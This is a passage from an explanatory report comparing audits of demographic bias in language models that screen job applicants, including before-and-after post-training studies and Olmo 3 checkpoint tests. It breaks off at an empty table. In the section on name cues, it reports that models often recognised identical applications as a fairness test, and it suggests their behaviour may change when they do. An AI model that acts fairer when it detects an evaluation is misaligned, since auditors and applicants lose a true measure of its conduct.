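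An average gap of zero can therefore hide opposite preferences in different jobs. Suppose a model fills 100 construction jobs and 100 care jobs, choosing men for 80 of the construction jobs and women for 80 of the care jobs. It has chosen 100 men and 100 women, yet a woman who applies for construction work has a 20% chance against an equally qualified man. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measured this sorting with the dissimilarity index:

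index = ½ × sum over occupations of |share of women's callbacks − share of men's callbacks|

The index is 0 if men and women get the same mix of jobs and 1 if they never get jobs in the same occupation. In the example it is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. For the real models, with callbacks split equally, it ranged from about 0.21 for Granite and Qwen2.5 to 0.38 for Gemma 2.

Models also estimated higher salaries for men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering both sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the gap was $899.

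Besides names and pronouns, these versions differed in their descriptions, which used words such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. In a smaller test on four models, the researchers gave both sexes the same descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one in the senior role. Masculine descriptions raised it in every case, so much of the original gap came from the wording.

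A salary estimate is also different from a hiring decision. A model that accurately predicted current pay would give lower figures for women, who earn less on average, and could still prefer a woman for the interview. But an employer that based its offers on such estimates would perpetuate the pay gap.

### Promotions and layoffs

A model that favours women for a job won't necessarily spare them from a layoff. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models pairs of documents and asked them to choose one person from each pair. Being chosen was good in 12 scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the other 12, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

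The models chose women in 56.4% of the favourable decisions. The figure fell to 54.1% without the line stating each person's gender, though the names still indicated it. The models showed no significant preference in the two medical scenarios, which were about urgent treatment and an organ transplant.

The models chose men for 51.3% of the unfavourable outcomes, and almost no individual model showed a significant gap. If the models simply treated women better, that figure should have been about 56%. The order of the candidates also mattered much less than in the favourable decisions, where the first person listed won 57.2% of the time. The documents in the unfavourable scenarios may have made the choice clearer, so that gender and order had less effect. The models may also have been more careful with decisions that harm someone, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

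Ethnicity had little effect in either kind of decision. When the documents stated a candidate's ethnicity, the models chose white candidates slightly less often for favourable outcomes. The association was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it disappeared when only the names indicated ethnicity. For unfavourable outcomes, no model showed a significant difference.

### Disability and age

Many models favour women, but disabled candidates do not get the same advantage. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) had five models choose between three candidates with the same name, sex and race, who differed only in whether they answered yes, answered no or refused to answer when asked if they had a disability. Every model chose the candidate without a disability most often, in all 16 occupations. Two models preferred the candidate who refused to answer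 over the one with a disability, and GPT-4o-mini did the reverse.

The prompt said that the candidates had similar qualifications and required a choice, so the models had little besides demographics to base it on. The experiment shows the direction of the preference, but not how often it would determine a real hiring decision. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. In the same study, the models mostly preferred women. When asked for reasons, Mistral 7B argued in one case that a woman would add diversity to a human resources team, and in another that a candidate without a disability had managed without accommodations.

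Evidence on age is harder to interpret. Stanford Report (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote CVs for men and women and then rated them. It rated older men above older women and younger applicants. But according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, the chatbot had also portrayed the women as younger and less experienced. Its ratings partly reflect differences it had written into the CVs, so they are not comparable with ratings of counterfactual pairs.

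*Over 45 and looking for a job?*, a Pursuit article by a University of Melbourne researcher, reports bias against older applicants. In *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*, Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) interviewed chatbots about age and gender and found that they were often much less cautious about older age. The study did not test hiring decisions, but it suggests that a model that treats women well may not treat older people well.

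The table lists the main results, for the newest models where there is a choice. The studies use different designs and scales, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

| Attribute | Study | Signal | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Gao and colleagues | Name | Models of 2025 and 2026 | Black names called back 0.1 to 1.6 points more often |
| Race | Rozado | Name and stated ethnicity | 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 | White candidates chosen very slightly less often; no gap with names alone |
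| Race | Ul Haq and colleagues | Name or stated ethnicity | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | No significant effect |
| Gender | Gao and colleagues | Name | Models of 2025 and 2026 | From 0.1 points in favour of men to 2.1 in favour of women |
| Gender | Rozado | Name and stated gender | 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 | Women chosen for 56.4% of good outcomes and 48.7% of bad ones |
| Gender | Ul Haq and colleagues | Name or stated gender | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | No significant effect |
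| Gender | Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns and descriptions | Five models, including GPT-4o-mini | Men's salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
| Age | Stanford Report | Age and experience in CVs that ChatGPT wrote | ChatGPT | Older men rated highest |
| Disability | Kamruzzaman and Kim | Answer to a disability question | Five models of 2024 or earlier | Candidates without a disability chosen most often |

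### Why the audits disagree

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement, since studies of GPT-3.5 also conflict. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men, and Keita and colleagues found that it gave men higher salaries. An and colleagues, however, found that it gave women higher scores, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it gave women higher hiring recommendations. OpenAI released several versions under that name, so the audits may not have tested exactly the same model. But the task probably accounts for much of the difference.

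Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar split. It slightly favoured women when Gao and colleagues gave it a full profile, but favoured men when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave it only a title and a job advertisement. With no CV, the model had little to rely on except what it associated with the job. In the same experiment, its predecessor, Llama 3, instead chose women 73% of the time.

Occupation can also change the result. Gaebler and colleagues studied only teaching, where two thirds of the real applicants were women. The wording of an advertisement may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Sivakaminathan and Musi's finding that advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT repeated this framing when it evaluated candidates. In the Indian data, Llama 3.1 was 7.6 points more likely to choose a woman if the advertisement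 mentioned career counselling, and less likely to choose one if it mentioned web development or accounting.

Another difficulty is that a model may miss the demographic signal in a CV. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the race or ethnicity on a sample of their CVs, the models correctly identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time. They identified the white versions only 8% of the time, and usually answered that they could not tell. A comparison between Black and white candidates may therefore partly compare a CV that signals race with one that doesn't.

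Most of these audits also use American racial categories. For India, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another that changed names in interview transcripts to vary caste, gender and region and found no significant effect. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to researchers who test a single condition and rarely check that their test could detect bias.

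### Effects that cancel out

Even within one occupation, a model can apply different standards to different groups and still give them the same average score. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) studied this at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining every level of skill, experience, reputation, price and other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated each profile's chance of being hired for 16 versions of a project, on a ten-point scale.

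On average, a woman's name raised the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic man's name by 0.001, compared with a European man's name. Neither effect was statistically significant. But the model weighed other attributes differently for each group. It was stricter with women who charged less than the client's target rate and more lenient with women who lacked experience.

An Arabic name slightly lowered a developer's score if he matched the project perfectly, but raised it if he lacked experience. A perfect match scored 0.026 points lower with an Arabic name than with a European one. If he had too little experience but matched in every other way, an Arabic name reduced the usual penalty by 0.071 points, so he scored 0.045 points higher than an equally inexperienced developer with a European name. These differences are tiny beside the penalty for inexperience, which was about 2.25 points. Still,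 for a client who considered only perfect matches, the model would consistently put Arabic names at a disadvantage. Demographic characteristics had more influence in a preliminary test where the model compared profiles side by side.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless ones and found that the effect of adding a name varied with the model and the CV. One version of ChatGPT rated an underqualified candidate's CV higher when it had a Black name, but not a Hispanic or white one. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified candidate's CV lower when it had a name from any of the three groups.

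Opposite effects can also cancel out across individual applicants. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, changing the candidate's name changed the answer from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b in 12% of pairs, more than twice the rate for GPT-3.5. The model favoured the Black name in 1,421 of those pairs and the white name in 1,382, so its overall racial gap was close to zero.

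## Comparing the same models before and after post-training

Two teams have each used a hiring test to compare base models with their post-trained versions. Wang and colleagues found that post-training strengthens models' preference for women and Black candidates, and their bias against disabled candidates. Bone and colleagues found only one consistent change, a shift against older candidates. Both teams also found that post-training makes models respond much more to qualifications, which makes an increase in bias harder to interpret.

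### Ten pairs of models

Wang and colleagues tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models on 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they invented 100 candidates and made eight versions of each CV, one for every combination of man or woman, Black or white, and disabled or not. They drew 400 pairs of CVs per occupation, always from two different candidates, so each model made 70,800 choices.

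The before-and-after comparison covers fewer models because many developers don't release their base models. It uses Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and AI2's Olmo, in sizes from three billion to 72 billion parameters. The ten pairs include only nine base models because Qwen3-30B is the base of two finished models, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The comparison excludes one small Qwen model because its base version too rarely gave a usable answer.

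They put all 1,345,200 choices by these 19 models into one regression, which estimates how much weight the base models give to each characteristic and how much post-training adds. For women, the calculation is:

weight after post-training = 0.0255 + 0.1008 = 0.1263

increase = 0.1008 ÷ 0.0255 = 395%

The published figure is 396%, and the difference is due to rounding. The table gives the same calculation for every characteristic. The first three rows are log discrimination ratios, where zero means equal treatment.

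| Characteristic | Base models | After post-training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 0.0255 | 0.1263 | 396% |
| Black rather than white | 0.0187 | 0.0960 | 413% |
| Disabled rather than not | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 152% |
| One more year of education | 0.0214 | 0.0967 | 352% |
| One more year of work experience | 0.0938 | 0.3994 | 326% |
| Grade average, one standard deviation higher | 0.1422 | 0.4964 | 249% |
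| Technology skills the job calls for | 0.0881 | 0.2953 | 235% |
| General skills, one standard deviation higher | 0.0741 | 0.3041 | 310% |

The percentage changes are large because the starting values are tiny. The base models choose a woman over an equally qualified man 50.6% of the time, and the post-trained models do so 53.2% of the time. The rate for choosing a Black candidate over an equally qualified white one rises from 50.5% to 52.4%. The rate for choosing a disabled candidate over an equally qualified one without a disability falls from 49.1% to 47.8%.

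Dividing by such small numbers also makes the percentages unstable. The 95% confidence interval for the base models' preference for women runs from about 0.017 to 0.034. The same result after post-training would be an increase of 650% if the true value were at the low end and 270% if it were at the high end. The first version of the study, which covered 27 models, reported increases of 325% for women, 330% for Black candidates and 171% for the disability penalty. The change in the coefficient, 0.10 for women with a standard error of 0.007, is a better figure to remember than the percentage.

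The direction of the results is more secure. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of all 29 models with two machine-learning methods that can pick up more complicated patterns than a regression. The estimates for women in post-trained models were 0.138 and 0.076 with these methods, compared with 0.119 in the regression. Every demographic effect kept its sign and was larger in post-trained models than in base models. The contrast between disability and the other two attributes also remained when they dropped Olmo 3 7B, the model with the largest disability effect.

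In post-trained models, the effects of sex, race and disability are roughly additive. A Black woman has about a 55% chance of being chosen over an equally qualified white man, and a disabled Black woman has about a 53% chance against a white man without a disability. Black men also have an advantage, whereas most of the older models An and colleagues tested scored them below white men.

### Whether post-training amplifies the bias

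The table also shows that post-training raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. The base models chose almost at random. The regression's measure of fit, which is zero for guessing and one for perfect prediction, was −0.003 for the base models and 0.29 after post-training. A candidate with five more years of experience than an otherwise equal rival won 62% of the time with the base models and 88% with the post-trained ones.

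Suppose a model gives each candidate a score, adds random noise to it, and picks the candidate with the higher total. A coefficient in this kind of regression measures how much a characteristic moves the score compared with the noise. If training halves the noise and changes nothing else, every coefficient doubles, including those for sex, race and disability. The measured bias would then double even though the model's underlying preferences had stayed the same.

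A base model given two CVs and asked to choose between them may not treat this as a question to answer, so any associations it has with the candidates would barely affect its output. Post-training teaches it to do the task, and associations it learned from ordinary text can then show up in its choices.

The weights on qualifications rose to between 3.4 and 4.5 times their original size, about four times on average. If post-training had simply multiplied every coefficient by four, the coefficients would have reached 0.10 for women, 0.075 for Black candidates and −0.14 for disabled candidates. The actual values were 0.126, 0.096 and −0.087. Most of the growth in the advantages for women and Black candidates therefore matches the general increase, though both grew somewhat more. The disability penalty grew much less than the general increase would predict.

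Another way to make the comparison is to ask how much of a qualification would offset each demographic effect:

women, base models: 0.0255 ÷ 0.0214 = 1.19 years of education

women, after post-training: 0.1263 ÷ 0.0967 = 1.31 years of education

disability, base models: 0.0345 ÷ 0.0214 = 1.61 years of education

disability, after post-training: 0.0871 ÷ 0.0967 = 0.90 years of education

These are calculations from the coefficients that Wang and colleagues published. So the advantage for women grew by about a tenth when measured in education, not by 396%, and the disability penalty shrank by 44%. Other qualifications give the same directions:

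| Effect measured in | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black candidates | Penalty for disabled candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 1.19 → 1.31 | 0.87 → 0.99 | 1.61 → 0.90 |
| Months of work experience | 3.3 → 3.8 | 2.4 → 2.9 | 4.4 → 2.6 |
| Standard deviations of grade average | 0.18 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.18 |
| Standard deviations of general skills | 0.34 → 0.42 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.29 |

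The base models' weight on education is uncertain, so the small rise from 1.19 to 1.31 could easily be chance. The weight on grades is much more precise, and measured against it, the advantage for women rose by about 40%, or roughly two standard errors. The disability penalty fell by about two standard errors when measured against either education or grades. These margins are rough because they assume that the errors in the published coefficients are independent, but they make it fairly likely that post-training gave sex a little more weight relative to qualifications and disability a little less.

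The abstract reports demographic effects equal to six months to one year of education, which is lower than some of these figures. That range matches the results for the full set of 20 post-trained models, which give education more weight than the ten in the comparison.

The appropriate measure depends on the question. For applicants, the actual chance of selection matters. A disabled candidate who competes against an equally qualified candidate loses slightly more often after post-training, and the model's improvement at reading grades does not offset that loss. Employers would not use a base model for this job, so they need to measure the post-trained model's bias, against either zero or human recruiters. Compared with employers in the field experiments, the 20 post-trained models favour women about three times as strongly, and their disability penalty is about an eighth as large.

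The relative measure is more useful for working out what training did, and it also shows how easily a candidate can overcome the bias. When a disabled candidate has one more year of education than the rival, the base models choose the disabled candidate 49.7% of the time, so the extra year does not quite offset the disability penalty. After post-training, the models choose the disabled candidate 50.2% of the time, so the extra year slightly outweighs the penalty. Post-training thus reduced the extra education disabled candidates need to draw level, even though it increased discrimination against them when candidates are otherwise equal.

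"Amplifies" is therefore accurate for the models' choices, but misleading if readers take it to mean that group membership became four or five times as important relative to merit.

### Extra credit for skills, and the cost of missing experience

Wang and colleagues also examined how group membership affects a choice. For example, a model may give one group more credit than another for the same qualification. To measure this, they let the weight on each qualification vary by group.

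General skills showed the largest difference. In the ten post-trained models, one standard deviation of extra skill raises the log-odds of being chosen by 0.171 for a white man without a disability and by 0.284 for a white woman without one. If two such men differ by that amount, the more skilled one is chosen 54% of the time. For two such women, the figure is 57%. Extra skill also helps Black and disabled candidates more than it helps white men without disabilities, by a similar amount.

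The researchers measured skills relative to the average, so with this credit a woman gains more than an equally skilled man if her skills are above average and loses more if they are below. A less skilled woman could therefore do worse than a man with the same skills, depending on the rest of her CV.

The base models already gave women 86% more credit for skills than they gave men (0.067 against 0.036), compared with 66% more after post-training. The base estimates are imprecise, but they don't suggest that this kind of favouritism grew faster than the overall weight on skills.

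The base models gave men and women almost exactly the same credit for work experience. After post-training, each year counts about 6% more for a woman than for a man. If the effect is as steady as the regression assumes, ten years of experience would raise a woman's log-odds by 0.23 more than a man's. Black candidates get a smaller bonus for experience, and disabled candidates seem to get slightly less credit than others, though the change for them could be due to chance.

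The other channel appears when a candidate has no work experience. These CVs have no work section, so they also omit general skills, which are mentioned only in the descriptions of past jobs. The table gives the log discrimination ratio for two otherwise equal candidates when both have experience and when neither does.

| | Base models, with experience | Base models, without | Post-trained, with experience | Post-trained, without |
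|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.149 | 0.080 |
| Black candidates | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.116 | 0.063 |
| Disabled candidates | −0.034 | −0.047 | −0.089 | −0.173 |

In the base models, missing experience has no significant effect on how any group is treated. In the post-trained models, missing experience roughly halves the advantages of women and Black candidates and nearly doubles the disability penalty. A disabled school leaver has a 45.7% chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal candidate without a disability, compared with 47.8% for a disabled candidate with a work history.

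This is better evidence than the headline percentages that post-training adds something new. Multiplying the base models' coefficients by four would change the effect of missing experience by only about −0.01 for women and −0.05 for disabled candidates. In the post-trained models, it changed by −0.07 and −0.08. The result for women is well outside the margin of error.

Wang and colleagues compare these patterns to statistical discrimination, economists' term for an employer who knows little about an applicant relying on beliefs about the applicant's group. The comparison fits the results for disability well, but fits those for women and Black candidates less well. A model that treated belonging to either group as a sign of higher ability should favour these candidates more when it has less information, but these models favour them less. The models may give women and Black candidates extra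 credit for qualifications they can demonstrate, without treating them as stronger candidates when the CV contains little information. The experiment measures only choices, so it can't confirm what assumptions lie behind them.

Post-training also made the disability penalty vary by occupation. The penalty was about the same in every occupation in the base models, but in the post-trained models it is larger where disabled workers are more common. With pay and total employment at their averages, it is 0.05 in the occupation where disabled workers are rarest and 0.12 in the one where they are most common.

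Women's advantage became larger in better-paid occupations. Most models showed the opposite pattern in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's experiment, which gave the models no CVs.

### A test with names and graduation dates

Bone and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of ten models, each from a different developer. They chose models released in 2025 or later, with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The 76 occupations usually require a bachelor's degree. The prompts contained short profiles, not full CVs. The altered candidate's graduation year implied that they were either at most 35 or at least 45.

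The regression on all ten models is similar to the one for the Llama, Qwen and Olmo pairs, but its coefficients are differences in callback rates. Post-training raised the callback rate for Black names by 1.5 percentage points relative to white names, and for women's names by 1.1 points relative to men's. It lowered the rate for older candidates by 3.6 points relative to younger ones. With callback rates around 50%, that is a fall of about 7%, although the paper describes it as "3.6% less likely".

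The results for individual models show which of these averages to trust. Each cell gives the base model's result, then the post-trained model's. The first three columns show gaps in percentage points, and the last shows the weight the model gives to how well a candidate's skills match the advertisement.

| Model | Black names | Women's names | Older candidates | Weight on skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
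| Ernie 4.5 | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → −2 | 1.71 → 1.97 |
| Falcon H1 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 5 | −4 → −2 | 1.92 → 3.13 |
| Gemma 3 | −7 → 0 | 1 → 4 | −1 → −2 | 0.30 → 3.29 |
| GLM 4 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 0 | −6 → −13 | 2.22 → 3.01 |
| Granite 4 | −6 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 0 → −10 | 0.03 → 2.83 |
| Ministral 3 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | −2 → −6 | 0.59 → 2.55 |
| Moonlight | 0 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 0 → −5 | 0.06 → 0.81 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 1 → 0 | 3 → 10 | 0 → −5 | 0.20 → 1.79 |
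| Olmo 3 | 2 → 0 | 3 → 2 | −5 → −9 | 1.30 → 2.37 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −1 → 1 | 0 → 2 | −3 → −1 | 2.23 → 2.96 |

The change for race comes mostly from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions strongly favoured white names and whose post-trained versions treat the two groups almost equally. Without those two models, the average change is close to zero. Where post-training clearly altered the treatment of Black names, it mostly removed a bias against them, except in Moonlight, which went from neutral to favouring them by five points.

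Much of the change for women comes from Nemotron Nano 3. Without that model, the average change falls from 1.1 points to 0.5, which is small but still statistically significant. Women's lead grew in some models and shrank in others.

The change for age is more consistent. Eight of the ten models shifted against older candidates, by a median of 4.7 points. The other two, Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5, shifted in their favour by only 1.2 and 1.7 points. If each model were equally likely to shift in either direction, eight or more of ten would shift against older candidates about 5% of the time, so the count alone is suggestive. The evidence is stronger because the losses were typically larger than the gains. All ten post-trained models give older candidates fewer callbacks than younger ones, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points.

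The effect also appeared when the models instead rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10. Post-training lowered older applicants' ratings by 0.075 points relative to those of younger applicants. This change is very small, but it can still affect who falls below a cut-off.

Five of the base models (Gemma, Granite, Ministral, Moonlight and Nemotron) gave skills little weight, and after post-training they moved against older candidates by an average of about 5 points. The five that already gave weight to skills moved by about 2 points. This difference would be expected if the first group already had an age bias that random choices hid until the models learned to do the task. But GLM 4 doesn't fit that explanation, since its weight on skills rose by about a third while its age gap doubled.

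Bone and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in callback rates each kind of information explained. On average, qualifications explained 9.3% in the base models and 16.5% in the post-trained ones. Race, sex and age together explained 1.5% before post-training and 1.6% after. As in the experiment with labels, the post-trained models' choices depend more on qualifications, so group membership matters less by comparison. However, older applicants lose more callbacks after post-training than before.

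### Why the two experiments differ

The results look further apart than they are because the experiments use different scales. The table divides the log discrimination ratios by four to put both sets of pooled results on the percentage-point scale that Bone and colleagues used.

| | Wang and colleagues, base | Wang and colleagues, post-trained | Bone and colleagues, base | Bone and colleagues, post-trained |
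|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Black candidates | 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Disabled candidates | −0.9 | −2.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Older candidates | not tested | not tested | −2.1 | −5.7 |

The finished models favour women by almost the same amount in both experiments. The gender results differ mainly in the base models, which already favoured women's names by two points in one experiment but barely responded to a stated gender in the other. For race, the average changes are similar, at 1.9 and 1.5 points, but in the experiment that used names the change comes from a few models. The results on disability and age don't conflict, because each team found a penalty for one and did not test the other.

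The choice of models accounts for some of the difference. One set comes from three developers and includes several sizes of the same family, so something particular to Meta's or Alibaba's post-training could affect several pairs at once. The other set has one model per developer, which better shows whether a change is general but makes the average sensitive to a single unusual model.

The answer format may also matter. In one experiment the models wrote "1" or "2", so the answer contained no information about the candidate. In the other they had to write the chosen candidate's name, and software blocked any text that didn't lead to one of the two names. A base model that ignores the CVs will still assign one name a higher probability as text, for example because it is more common, and that could look like racial bias. This would help explain why base Gemma and Granite, which gave skills little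 or no weight, penalised Black names by six or seven points, and why the gap vanished once they had learned the task. But base Moonlight also ignored skills and showed no racial gap, so this is only a possible explanation.

The signals themselves probably matter most for race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names, explicit labels, dialect and earlier conversations as signals of a user's race. The prompts asked for advice about health, salaries or the law, not about hiring. The researchers then asked three models to infer each user's race and allowed "Unknown" as an answer. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B inferred that a user was Black more than 99% of the time when the user was explicitly labelled as Black. When the only clue was a first name common among Black Americans, GPT-5.2 inferred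 this 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama 5% to 11%.

The race that a model inferred generally predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had meant to signal. If the same is true of hiring, names that the model doesn't connect with a group will have little effect, so experiments with names will find less racial bias than experiments with labels. Names and labels can even show bias in opposite directions. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, Tonneau and colleagues found that one signal showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage.

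Models can do better than those percentages at recognising names when the names are clear and they are asked directly. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, every model correctly classified the first and last names in the experiment as Black, Hispanic or white. Bone and colleagues used distinctive surnames as well as first names, which should signal race more strongly than first names alone. But a model that can classify a name does not necessarily take race into account when comparing two project managers.

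Audits of newer finished models fit this explanation. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for an operations manager's job from 0 to 100. Each prompt stated the applicant's race, gender, age group, citizenship and education, and was otherwise identical. All 18 models rated Black applicants higher than white ones, by 1.14 points on average, and 17 rated women higher than men, by 0.37 on average. A degree added 2.13 points. These effects were additive, so white men without degrees received the lowest ratings.

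Old applicants scored 0.38 points lower than young ones. All the applicants had eight years of relevant experience and three years in their current position, which largely avoids the confusion of age with slow career progress that graduation dates create. A post-trained model responds more to the details of a CV, so its ratings may be more likely than its base version's to reflect a slow career. This could explain some of the 3.6-point shift against older candidates. Chupilkin's result suggests that age itself also counts against applicants, but less. The age effect is a third the size of the race effect when the test uses labels, but nearly five times the size of the race effect when it uses names and graduation dates. The effects in Chupilkin's experiment may also be smaller than they would be for weaker candidates, because the average rating was almost 95 and one in seven was exactly 100.

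When names are the only cue to race, current models show very little racial bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 differences between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, and they shortlisted the two groups almost equally often. In the rankings, appearing first on the list mattered about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference.

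The same study suggests another reason for caution with explicit comparisons. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under names from four racial groups and asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applications differed in quality, they volunteered this only 2% of the time. The CVs in the experiment with labels also differed in quality, but each stated the candidate's race and disability status, which could lead a post-trained model to treat the task as a test. A base model has not been trained in how an assistant should behave in a test. Some of the change after post-training might therefore occur only when a model recognises the task as a test, which neither before-and-after comparison measured.

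If applicants give only their names, an American employer should therefore not expect the full racial effect found in the experiment with labels. The labels matter more when application forms ask about race, gender or disability and the model receives the answers.

### What post-training includes

Wang and colleagues describe the difference between their base and finished models as the causal effect of alignment. Comparing versions of the same model rules out differences in architecture and in most of the training text. But the comparison measures the combined effect of all the post-training, which usually includes SFT, preference tuning and some reinforcement learning, on data that covers mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation as well as fairness and safety.

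The stages could work against each other. Suppose SFT raised the log discrimination ratio for women by 0.15 and preference tuning lowered it by 0.05. The comparison would show an increase of 0.10, the same as if preference tuning had caused the whole change. A developer who altered the preference data in response might remove the effect that was reducing the bias.

Bone and colleagues acknowledge that their ten-model comparison can't identify which post-training step is responsible, though their test of Olmo's intermediate versions points to SFT. Wang and colleagues looked for causes in the SFT data and inside the models' layers, but their matched pairs include only the first and last versions of each model. The 396% increase for women and the 3.6-point drop for older candidates are therefore effects of post-training as a whole, not estimates of the effect of preference tuning.

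## Which stage of training introduces the change

Tests of Olmo 3 suggest that most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of post-training. In a hiring test, SFT roughly doubled the penalty for older candidates, and the later stages left it almost unchanged. It is less clear which training examples are responsible. A bias that appears during SFT may also have started in the base model's training text.

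### Why Olmo 3 makes the test possible

Outside researchers can test only the finished version of a closed model such as GPT-5. Some developers of open models also publish the base model, which made the before-and-after comparisons possible. For Olmo 3, AI2 published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage of training, along with the data used in that stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same job applications. If a bias appears in one checkpoint but not in the one before it, the training between them introduced it.

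The Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without long written reasoning, goes through SFT, then DPO on about 260,000 prompts, then RLVR on mathematics, programming and general chat (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

The base model's training and SFT are less separate than this suggests. AI2 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in a late part of the base model's training, so the base model has already seen some of what post-training teaches. AI2 also started the Instruct version's SFT from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, because this raised benchmark scores by an average of 3.3 points. Comparing the base model with the Instruct version's SFT checkpoint therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of fine-tuning on two datasets.

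How much each stage changes the model also depends on the order of the stages. SFT comes first, so the model learns to answer questions mostly during SFT. If AI2 had applied DPO directly to the base model, DPO might have produced much of the same change.

### Age and merit in the hiring test

Bone and colleagues ran their hiring test, with names and graduation dates, on four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. The first three rows show gaps in callback rates in percentage points, and the last shows the weight on how well a candidate's skills match the advertisement.

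| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black names | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Women's names | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Older candidates | −5.1 | −10.1 | −9.4 | −9.3 |
| Weight on skills | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.27 | 2.38 |

The five-point change for older candidates at SFT is far outside the margin of error, while the small improvements in later stages are within it. SFT also removed the base model's slight preference for Black names. Women's lead hardly changed at any stage.

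SFT contributed about 60% of the increase in the weight the model gives to skills, DPO about 30% and RLVR about 10%. Bone and colleagues therefore suggest that SFT may make the model both better at picking qualified candidates and more biased against older ones.

Dividing the age penalty by the weight on skills shows whether age became more important relative to merit:

base: 5.1 ÷ 1.30 = 3.9

after SFT: 10.1 ÷ 1.94 = 5.2

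after DPO: 9.4 ÷ 2.27 = 4.1

after RLVR: 9.3 ÷ 2.38 = 3.9

By this measure, SFT made age about a third more important relative to skills, and the later stages brought the ratio back to where it started. They did this mainly by increasing the weight on skills, so older candidates still lose about nine points, compared with five in the base model. The result also depends on which qualification is used for comparison. The age penalty fell at SFT and kept falling relative to the weight on how well a candidate's previous job title matches the vacancy, although the base model's weight on job titles is imprecise.

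The results are similar when measured by how much of the variation in callback rates each kind of information explains. SFT raised the share explained by qualifications by about 4 percentage points and the share explained by race, sex and age by 1.2. DPO raised the share explained by qualifications by another 1.6 points and lowered the share explained by race, sex and age by 0.9.

These results come from one model, and Bone and colleagues warn against inferring too much from them. The small effect of DPO may be specific to AI2's method. In many of its preference pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the better answer and a very small one wrote the worse answer, so the pairs mostly teach general competence. A developer whose raters compare answers about people could get a different result.

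### Women in stories

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied the same stages in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using stories instead of job applications. They had the four checkpoints write 19,200 short stories about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. For half of the stories, the prompt stated the worker's gender, and for the rest it told the model to fill in missing details such as name and gender.

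Another language model read each story and classified the worker as male, female or neither. When the prompt stated a gender, the classification matched it 90.5% of the time. For the stories where Olmo chose the gender, the researchers used a regression to compare the odds of a female character at each stage, adjusting for occupation, education and the randomness setting. The last column of the table converts these odds into percentages for an occupation where half of the base model's characters are women.

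| Checkpoint | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Share of women, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
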